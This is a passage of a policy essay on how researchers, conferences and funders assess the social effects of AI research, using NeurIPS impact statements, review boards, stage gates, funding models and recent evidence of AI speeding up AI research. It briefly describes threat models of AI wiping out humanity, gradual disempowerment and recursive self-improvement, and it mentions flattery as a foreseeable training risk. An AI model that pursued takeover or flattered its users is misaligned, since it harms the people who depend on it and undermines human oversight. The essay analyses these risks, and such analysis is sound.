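Most authors did leave the subject out. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of 2,334 (33%). A year earlier, about 90% of papers had contained some kind of statement. The search may have missed discussions that used other words. The researchers read 12 of the papers without a match and found no such discussion, but 12 is a small sample. If 22% of the papers without a match had contained a discussion, there would still have been a 5% chance of finding none among the 12. Even then, fewer than half of all the papers would have discussed effects on society.

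Liu and colleagues then read a random 231 of these discussions:

| What the discussion did | Share |
|---|---|
| Described positive effects | 36% |
| Warned against using the method in the wrong setting | 18% |
| Warned of malicious users | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce a harm | 11% |
| Said that theoretical work has no effect on society | 8% |
| Carried out a way to reduce a harm | 2% |

Many authors assigned responsibility for possible harms to others. They blamed whoever might supply biased data or misuse the method, told practitioners to take care without saying how, or left the matter to future research. Some argued that their paper added no harm beyond what its field already caused. That may be true of each paper, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the effect of the field as a whole.

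Ethics reviews also had more influence from 2021, because the organisers announced that they could reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. Liu and colleagues examined 96 reviews of 50 papers. The reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, stayed private, so the sample mostly shows how the process treated accepted papers.

Some of the reviews changed the research. One reviewer objected to an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and the authors agreed to replace it, explaining that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. Another reviewer recommended removing an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive. But in two-thirds of the reviews, reviewers asked authors to add something to the paper, and in only 6% did they ask them to remove something. In about half, they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, while in 27% they asked for steps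 to reduce it. Authors read these comments after seeing their technical scores.

### The wording in 2026

NeurIPS still requires the checklist and, in its 2026 template, asks authors whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. They answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification. The organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but "no" is not usually a reason for rejection. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) tells authors to consider negative effects but doesn't require a separate section on them. It also bans research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal.

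The guidance on foundational research matters most for intermediate discoveries. The organisers expect many papers to have no particular application. Authors should mention a harm only if there is a direct path to it. For instance, a paper on better image generators could mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic way to train neural networks need not, even though the method would let people train deepfake generators faster.

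Under this rule, Goodfellow and colleagues should have mentioned fake images in 2014, because their method generated images. "Attention Is All You Need", which tested the transformer mainly on translation, would probably not have had to mention language models writing propaganda. The rule would also exempt many of the general improvements in coding and reasoning that Anthropic says led to Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking.

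This exemption is reasonable, because if every paper on training methods carried the same warning about deepfakes, readers would learn nothing from it. But general methods are also the hardest discoveries to assess, and the exemption leaves that work to someone other than their authors. A funder could assess such papers together, for example by asking each year how much all the new training methods had reduced the cost of a given capability.

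### Did the predictions come true?

None of these studies compared authors' predictions with what later happened, and no other published study appears to have done so. The research on NeurIPS therefore shows how much authors wrote and which topics they covered, but not whether their predictions were right.

The impact statement for GPT-3 listed misinformation, phishing and fraudulent student essays among the likely misuses, and all three are now common. It also discussed bias and energy use, which remain concerns. Its main parts didn't deal with employment or with people becoming attached to chatbots. This is a respectable record, but the statement took unusual effort and the paper was unusually important, so it is weak evidence of how well a paragraph written in an hour would predict a paper's effects.

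A wider check would be harder, because few authors gave a probability or a date. A claim that a method "could be used for surveillance" can hardly turn out to be false. Researchers could still choose papers from 2020 whose methods people later used, list the serious harms that followed, and count how many the authors had named. They could use the collection of statements that Ashurst and colleagues published.

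### Withholding money until researchers answer

American universities already have institutional review boards that review some research before it starts, to protect the people who take part in experiments. Under federal rules, the boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. A project with no human participants can avoid this review entirely, even if it goes on to affect millions of people.

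Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, is meant to fill this gap. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues designed it with the university's institute for human-centred AI, which awards research grants. The institute first chooses proposals on their merits. The applicants then write a short statement about their project's risks to society and what they will do about them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes. The researchers don't receive the money until they complete the process.

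*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) reports on the first year, which covered 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, potential for both good and harmful uses, and data that represented some groups poorly. All the researchers who answered a survey said they were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design.

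The 58% figure comes from only about 26 people, and its 95% interval runs from 37% to 77%. The team that ran the review also asked the questions, and there was no comparison group. The evaluation didn't test whether the changes prevented any harm. Even so, researchers who haven't started a project can collect different data or work with different partners, whereas a NeurIPS author can usually only add a paragraph. The panel also supplied outside expertise, which 31 of the 37 NeurIPS authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey did without.

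Other grant programmes at Stanford have since adopted the review. Its founders hope that other universities will copy it, which would require willing faculty and a funder prepared to withhold money. The panel only considers projects that someone has already chosen to fund, so it can improve a project but has little say in whether a better one should be funded instead.

### Responsible innovation and the balloon experiment

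Another approach is to release money in stages and review the work's effects between them. Its best-known version comes from British research policy. In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten argued that researchers and funders share responsibility for where research leads, and that regulating products afterwards isn't enough. They described four habits:

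- Anticipation means asking "what if" questions about where the work could lead, without claiming to predict it.
- Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and motives.
- Inclusion means bringing the public and affected groups into the discussion early.
- Responsiveness means changing direction when the answers call for it.

Impact statements mostly involve the first two of these. Responsiveness is harder to arrange, but the framework's main case study shows one way.

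From 2010, British research councils funded Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a project that studied whether people could cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The researchers wanted to test part of the equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield. The water would have been harmless, but many people feared that the test would lead towards a technology that could change the world's climate.

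The councils put a stage gate before the test, which meant that the project had to satisfy an independent panel before it could continue. Engineers had long used such gates to decide whether a product was technically and commercially sound. The SPICE panel required the researchers to show five things: that the test was safe, that it complied with regulations, that they would explain its purpose clearly, that they had considered future applications and had a way to keep reviewing them, and that they had a way to learn what the public and other interested groups thought.

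When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied about safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three. The councils postponed the test that September, while environmental groups were campaigning against it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application for similar technology, which people connected with the project had filed before it began. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

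The gate worked fairly well as a method of assessing an intermediate step. It separated the experiment's negligible danger from what the experiment might lead to, and it took effect before the councils had committed to the test. But the panel did not uncover the patent application, which most of the team learned about only later. Nobody can say whether cancelling the test was right, because that depends on whether the technology would do more harm than good. Owen and Macnaghten helped to run the gate, so the 2013 account is partly a review of their own work.

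When an AI research project grows in steps, its funder could review each step before funding the next. For example, it might fund a trial of a method on a small model and review what the method does there before funding a trial on a large one. The staged release of GPT-2 applied a similar idea to publication. Such reviews keep mistakes easy to correct, as Collingridge advised.

### What funders ask for

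Funders can review research before it begins, but many of them ask mainly about benefits. Prunkl and colleagues give the example of the US National Science Foundation, which judges proposals on broader impacts as well as intellectual merit. The broader impacts criterion asks how the research will achieve outcomes that society wants, so applicants have little reason to mention harm.

UK Research and Innovation, which now includes the EPSRC, used to ask for a separate account of a project's "pathways to impact". It dropped this in 2020 so that researchers would build impact into the proposal itself, according to Prunkl and colleagues. Its standard application asks about the ethical and responsible-innovation issues the work raises, and applicants who see none must explain why. This is a better question than NeurIPS's because the funder can still decline to fund the work.

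The European Union asks the most specific questions. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, complete an ethics self-assessment with a section on AI. One question is whether the system could harm society or the environment when used as intended or in other plausible ways. Its examples include democracy, the labour market and mass surveillance. Ethics experts screen proposals that raise serious issues, and the European Commission can write the experts' conditions into the grant agreement.

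A funder can also try to limit certain side effects when it invites proposals. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals on the safety of systems that learn. They ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. This rule addresses the capabilities externality that worried Hendrycks and Mazeika, but it still allows projects that improve safety directly and also make models more capable.

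A funder choosing between whole fields needs notes on the effects of fields as well as projects. Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote such notes in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually known as ARCHES. They examined 29 directions for AI research that might reduce the risk of human extinction, and noted the possible negative side effects of each. They warned that progress in any of these directions could do harm if people used it without enough forethought.

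Such a note is more useful than a general warning if it identifies who would use the result and for what. As a hypothetical example, tools that show how a model reaches its answers could help auditors find dangerous behaviour and help engineers build stronger models faster. A funder who read this could ask which group would get the tools first and how much each would gain. But the ARCHES notes are arguments without estimates of how likely or large the effects would be, so a funder can use them to decide what to check but not to rank the research directions.

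### What a pilot is worth

A funder who suspects that a project could do harm might pay for a small pilot before deciding. The value of the pilot depends on what it would lead the funder to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has an 80% chance of being harmless and worth 100, and a 20% chance of being harmful and worth −300. Funding it outright is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

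on average, so the funder should go ahead if there is no other option.

Now suppose that a pilot costs 5 and detects three harmful projects in four, with no false alarms. The funder stops any project that the pilot flags. Harmful projects then get through only 5% of the time instead of 20%, and the expected value is

0.8 × 100 − 0.05 × 300 − 5 = 60

The pilot triples the value of the decision, and the gain of 40 is eight times its cost.

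False alarms reduce this gain because they stop harmless projects. If the pilot wrongly flags a quarter of harmless projects, the funder loses a quarter of the 80 that these projects contribute, and the value falls from 60 to 40. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the value falls to 20, and the pilot is no better than funding the project outright.

Rivals also reduce the gain, because stopping a harmful project achieves nothing if somebody else completes it. Without false alarms, the pilot prevents an expected loss of 45 (15% of 300). If rivals complete half of the projects that the funder stops, half of that loss still occurs, and the pilot's value falls from 60 to 37.5. The pilot stops being worth its price when rivals complete about 89% of the stopped projects.

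When both problems are present, rivals also rescue some of the harmless projects that the funder stopped by mistake. If f is the share of harmless projects that the pilot wrongly flags, and r is the chance that a rival completes a stopped project, the value is

60 − 80f(1 − r) − 45r

| False alarms | Rivals complete | Value with the pilot | Gain over funding outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 | 40 |
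| 25% | None | 40 | 20 |
| None | 50% | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| 25% | 50% | 27.5 | 7.5 |

The last row still favours the pilot, but the gain is less than a fifth of what it first seemed. The formula also assumes that a rival's version arrives at once and does the same damage. If rivals are a year behind, stopping the project gives others a year to prepare. If rivals are more careless, stopping it could make the outcome worse, and the funder might do better to pay for the project and require safeguards.

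A pilot can be worthwhile even for a project that looks fairly safe. With no false alarms or rivals, this pilot would be worthwhile if the chance of harm were above 2.2%. A false-alarm rate of 10% raises that threshold to 6.4%, because when harm is rare, most of the projects that a pilot could stop are harmless.

The same arithmetic applies to impact statements. Suppose a statement takes up researchers' time worth 0.1 and leads the funder to stop 2% of harmful projects. It then prevents an expected loss of 1.2, twelve times the value of that time. A conference can't prevent as much harm with the same statement, because the research already exists and the organisers can at most prevent the harm from publishing it there.

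The least certain number in the example is the pilot's detection rate of three in four harmful projects. Nobody has measured such a rate for NeurIPS reviewers or Stanford's panel, and it would depend heavily on the kind of harm. For example, a funder could have foreseen the risk of flattery from the 2017 experiments on human feedback, but not the risk of a race between companies.

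## Whether to attend to the endpoint or to the steps

A pilot helps a funder decide about one project after someone has already chosen which kinds of project to consider. That earlier choice depends on whether the largest effects of AI research will come when it reaches its endpoint or along the way.

### The case for the endpoint

Many researchers are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, or with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all of it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain goes from fully automating programming to building superintelligence during 2027. In one ending the AI systems wipe out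 humanity, and in the other a small group of people gains power over everyone else.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gave the reason for concentrating on the last step. He described a future "directed by the values of one to 10 minds". He said that at present nobody would get to choose those values, because nobody has worked out how to specify an AI system's values. If he is right, earlier changes matter mainly through their effect on those few minds and the people who build them.

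He and his co-writers still follow the steps closely. *AI 2027* opens with unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025, and its writers later graded those early predictions to learn how far away the endpoint was. They treat the steps more as evidence about the endpoint than as effects that deserve attention in themselves.

Forethought disagrees with this position but presents the best case for it, which rests on two beliefs. The first is that progress will be too fast for anyone to develop and spread other important technologies before AGI arrives. The second is that people who prepare now have unusual leverage in a sudden transition, because few others will be paying attention and the world will still look much as it does today.

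The main objection to focusing on the endpoint is that the world may have changed by the time AGI arrives. Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote the Forethought essay, argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that much preparation assumes "present reality + AGI". If earlier AI systems have already changed governments and public opinion, most of that preparation could be close to worthless. People might wish they had prepared for a government that can't cope, or for a public ready to support drastic measures.

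Someone who puts the endpoint first can answer that rapid progress leaves no time for such changes. Forethought replies that technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so systems weaker than AGI should be able to change a great deal. It adds that people sometimes adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. The objection is also stronger against some plans than others. A plan to persuade a particular regulator may fail if that regulator has lost power, but a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users would be useful in any of these worlds.

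### The case for the steps

Forethought argues that the order of changes matters, and also gives reasons to think that people working today can influence the early changes more easily than the later ones. Only people alive before a change can prepare for it, whereas people in the future can still work on later changes. By then, more people will probably be paying attention, and once AI can do this kind of work, its output may far outweigh anything people wrote years earlier. Early changes should also be easier to predict.

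The essay doesn't conclude that everyone should work on whatever comes first, because small changes tend to come before large ones and some distant problems need an early start. It tentatively predicts that the important early changes will be in how people find information and make decisions together, but it expresses more confidence that the order matters than that its guess about the order is correct.

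An early change can also go badly. One reader of Vaintrob's post noted that a government would probably get powerful tools for forecasting and strategy before the public did. An authoritarian government could use them to entrench itself permanently, without misleading anyone and perhaps without anyone knowing the tools existed. Vaintrob agreed that who gets access matters as well as what the tools do. Another commenter suggested that defenders might have an advantage, because it is often easier to check whether a proposal concentrates power than to devise one that doesn't. But defenders can only do this if they can see the proposals and know what to look for.

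A stronger objection is that many people already work on the steps. Employers, unions and ministries have strong reasons to study AI's effects on jobs, for instance, so one more funder may add little. Forethought's claim of neglect is more convincing for the order in which changes happen, which few people study.

### How far ahead experts can see

Some survey evidence supports the claim that earlier changes are easier to predict. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed 164 people who attended three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They call AI transformative if it replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Because that definition covers very different situations, they asked about several levels. A level could be reached by many narrow systems, each built for one class of task, or by a single broad system that can do many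 classes of task.

| Tasks people are paid for that AI could do | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, with narrow systems | 3 years | 12 years | 28 years |
| 90%, with narrow systems | 10 years | 25 years | 49 years |
| 90%, with one broad system | 16 years | 33 years | 60 years |
| 99%, with narrow systems | 22 years | 50 years | 97 years |
| 99%, with one broad system | 28 years | 56 years | 99 years |

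Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that the nearest level has the least uncertainty. This is true in years, since the first and last columns are 25 years apart in the top row and 71 in the bottom row. Proportionally, the top row has the wider range, with a last figure more than eight times the first, compared with three and a half times in the bottom row. Which comparison matters depends on the decision. For example, a union planning a retraining scheme needs to know whether it has three years or 28.

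The gap between groups of experts was also larger for distant levels. People who attended the conference on human-level AI expected every level sooner than the others did, and on a logarithmic scale the difference was about twice as large for the most distant level as for the nearest. A forecast of the endpoint therefore depends more on which experts a funder asks than a forecast of the nearer steps does.

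None of this shows that the forecasts for nearer levels were accurate. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Respondents also expected collections of narrow systems to reach each level before a single broad one, but most progress since then has come from general language models. That forecast could still come true, because nobody has yet shown that a system can do 90% of paid tasks, but it was a poor guide to which kind of system would advance first.

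### Whether there is an endpoint at all

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a decisive final step. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can have large effects, but they object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They distinguish between inventing a method, building applications, adopting them and reorganising work around them. Laboratories control the speed of invention, but people and institutions largely control the later stages, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs that had been arranged around a central steam engine.

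Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining how researchers choose their goals. Their 2025 paper *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* argues that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus, since people who say they are building it mean different things. The term also lets them put off awkward questions about what a system is for, on the grounds that it will eventually do everything. The paper calls for researchers to state specific goals and pursue several at once. On this view, an assessor should judge a discovery by its own effects rather than by how far it advances a goal with no agreed definition.

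A threshold can matter even if "AGI" is a bad name for it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company would reach this threshold when it would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Reaching it would be a fairly clear event and could make AI research far faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster research produces more methods but doesn't make hospitals or courts change any faster. The lack of upheaval in employment and economic output so far fits their account. Their reply is weaker for harms that don't depend on ordinary adoption. For example, a criminal with a model that finds software flaws can attack a hospital whether or not the hospital has reorganised its work.

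### Steps that add up to a catastrophe

A catastrophe could also happen without any decisive moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, even if no AI system ever disobeys an order. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. The effects also reinforce each other, because an industry that no longer depends on people can spend money to change laws and public opinion.

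Assessing discoveries one at a time would probably miss their cumulative effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that workers receive 60% of a country's income and that each of 20 successive discoveries reduces their share by 3% of its current value. Each discovery would look harmless on its own and might pass a careful review because of its benefits. Together, they would reduce the workers' share to about 33% of income (0.60 × 0.97^20).

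Critics ask why people would let this happen if their AI systems do what they are told. Voters would still have votes and shareholders would still own companies, and both could ask an AI adviser to warn them if their influence was slipping. Kulveit and colleagues essentially answer that everyone can see a problem coming and still be unable to stop it alone. A firm that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to a rival that doesn't, even if the owners of both would prefer to keep people in charge.

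That reply is strong for competition between countries, which have no common authority, but weaker within a country, where one law can bind all the competitors and governments have taxed and redistributed large fortunes before. The paper describes a mechanism and gives historical parallels, but does not estimate how likely the outcome is. Still, of these four positions, this one gives the most reason to track the combined effect of many discoveries.

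### Changing the order

People who think the order matters often recommend differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues later distinguished three kinds of technology worth speeding up: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it. Forethought would use the same approach to keep superintelligence from arriving suddenly in an unprepared world. Funders could speed up AI tools that help people coordinate or check claims, so that these tools exist before the most dangerous systems.

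A hypothetical example shows what bringing a defence forward could achieve. A dangerous technology will arrive in five years and a defence against it in seven, and each year that the technology exists without the defence carries a 3% chance of disaster, so the total risk is about 6%. If a funder brings the defence forward by a year, the risk falls to 3%. But the research may also help the people building the dangerous technology. If it brings their work forward by six months, the gap is 18 months and the risk is about 4.5%. If it brings their work forward by more than a year, the funder has increased the risk overall.

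If the funder speeds up the defence by some number of months, the gap therefore changes by that number multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the number of months the work speeds up the dangerous technology for each month it speeds up the defence. This spillover to the dangerous technology is the capabilities externality again, measured in time. It matters most in AI, because a system that can do safety research could probably do much other AI research too.

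That overlap is one reason to doubt that anyone can control the order. Some steps also have to come in a certain order, since nobody can automate safety research before AI can do research. And if a funder slows one line of work, a rival may just take it over. But governments have changed the timing of technologies before. After 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, which created a large market and helped bring down the cost of panels around the world. Speeding up a technology with money is much easier than slowing one down while competitors carry on.

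Anthropic is now trying a little of both. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a 30 November 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said the company had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. After training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using that model for research that makes later models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait.

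Fourteen days is a short head start. Tech Trenches also objects that no outsider can check either promise, because only Anthropic knew the original date and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. These criticisms are fair, but they concern verification and don't show that the delay isn't real. As the article notes, Anthropic had also told prospective shareholders about the delay, and a false statement to them could have legal consequences.

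Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practices that help Anthropic recruit staff and win customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so encourages others to race. The disagreement is like the one between Christiano and Habryka over ChatGPT, except that Anthropic is deliberately trying to influence its competitors.

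### Comparing probability, stakes and leverage

A funder can make the choice between endpoint and steps more explicit by multiplying three numbers. The first is the probability that the problem arises. The second is the stakes, meaning how much would be lost if nobody prepared. The third is leverage, the share of that loss that an extra $1 million of work would prevent. Here the numbers are invented and the stakes are in arbitrary units:

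| | Probability | Stakes | Leverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 0.2 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Steps | 0.8 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Steps, with the same leverage as the endpoint | 0.8 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.016 |

The endpoint's stakes are five times as high as the steps', but the steps rank higher in the second row because they are likelier and easier to influence. With equal leverage, the endpoint would rank higher. The steps need more than 1.25 times the endpoint's leverage to rank higher, because probability times stakes is 20 for the endpoint (0.2 × 100) and 16 for the steps (0.8 × 20).

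A factor of 1.25 is far smaller than the uncertainty in anyone's estimate of leverage, which nobody has measured for either kind of work. Forethought thinks early changes are easier to influence, while someone who favors focusing on the endpoint would say that the few people working on it each achieve more.

The table also treats the endpoint and the steps as separate, which Forethought denies. Suppose work on the steps leaves society better prepared and so prevents an extra 0.0004 of the endpoint's expected loss of 20. That adds 0.008 to the steps' score, so with equal leverage they score 0.024, more than the endpoint. If the work instead brings a dangerous endpoint closer and adds 0.008 to the expected loss, the steps score only 0.008.

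These reversals matter less if the funder can divide the money. Leverage usually falls as spending rises, because the best opportunities are funded first. If each doubling of spending on a problem prevents the same additional amount of loss, and the leverage figures in the table apply when the two problems receive equal amounts, the funder does best by dividing the budget in proportion to the products. Using the first two rows of the table, the endpoint gets 38% and the steps get 62%. With equal leverage, the endpoint gets 56% and the steps get 44%, so the ranking reverses but less than a fifth of the budget moves.

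### AI that speeds up AI research

Some intermediate discoveries change when the endpoint arrives, and AI that helps with AI research is the clearest case. In the extreme version, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors with little or no human help.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set its priorities. OpenAI judged this by its own measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to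 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express).

Later that month Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its Claude models lead under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

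Both announcements give some support to people who focus on the endpoint, because the tools for reaching it seem to be arriving. But they are also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since people still choose the goals and check the results. Evidence on whether progress itself has sped up would be more informative.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was well placed to assess this because Anthropic gave it access to training data, interviews with staff and results from unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October.

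Much of this rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in speed. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain.

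METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or one large discovery may have started it, but that METR didn't think any of these could explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR is much less sure of this figure than of the speed-up itself.

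The evidence has serious gaps because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. He is probably right, but withholding the details means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

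Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also summarises METR's reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But if AI takes over more research tasks, progress could accelerate further.

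Anthropic staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) explained that May that it had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a February risk report. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly.

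Even accurate answers about individuals wouldn't give the speed-up for the company, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which doesn't grow just because staff work faster. If progress grew with the square root of both labour and computing power, staff would have to do 2.9 times as much work (1.7 squared) to make progress 1.7 times as fast with the same growth in computing power.

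METR's finding supports the endpoint-first view in one respect, because it suggests there is less time for other changes to happen first. But METR also reports that most of the gain came from AI assisting people and little from AI working alone, which supports Forethought's claim that early tools shape what comes after them. In its May review, METR faulted Anthropic for largely overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. The finding doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, because it doesn't measure how fast the rest of society adopts what the laboratories build.

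### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A process that doubles in speed once is very different from one that keeps getting faster. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain this distinction in a 2025 essay for Forethought using r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total amount of research done on it doubles.

Imagine that AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research a month. But the next doubling is harder, because it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. The time between doublings therefore changes each time by a factor of

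2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last until something else runs out. When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, so progress slows even though the research needs no people. In later work, Davidson and Tom Houlden took 1.2 as their central estimate and treated values from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. That range includes both outcomes, and the formula leaves out the chance that experiments become the bottleneck.

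METR's finding doesn't settle the value of r, because research speeds up while AI is taking over a growing share of the work, even if r is below 1. In that case, research would slow down again once there was nothing left to take over. METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

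Anthropic's safety policy includes a formal test for the speed-up. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold, and in its filing for a stock market listing it said it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

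### The forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast five days after METR's report appeared. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

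They estimate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly what METR's figures imply, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up of that size by November a chance of less than 4%. They then tried several ways of extending the trend:

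| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's figures for automated research | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The forecast agrees with METR's finding but does not independently confirm it, because several of these methods use Anthropic's data about itself and the group says METR's report influenced it more than anything else. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the main conclusion.

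The group's forecasts have also moved a long way in a year. When it published *AI 2027*, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then recorded that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. By November, the three thought the AI-driven part of the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

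The forecasters deserve credit for publishing dates and revising them openly. But an organisation that changed its plans with each update would have changed them several times in a year.

In the invented comparison above, a funder who took the new forecasts seriously might raise the endpoint's probability from 0.2 to 0.35. The endpoint's product would then be 0.035, slightly more than the 0.032 for the steps, and its share of the budget would rise from 38% to 52%. A shorter timetable also changes which projects are worth funding within each share. A five-year study of how AI affects young workers would finish too late to help with a transition in 2027, but a tool that lets outsiders check a company's claims about its own research might be ready in time. The tool would also be useful even if the forecast is wrong.
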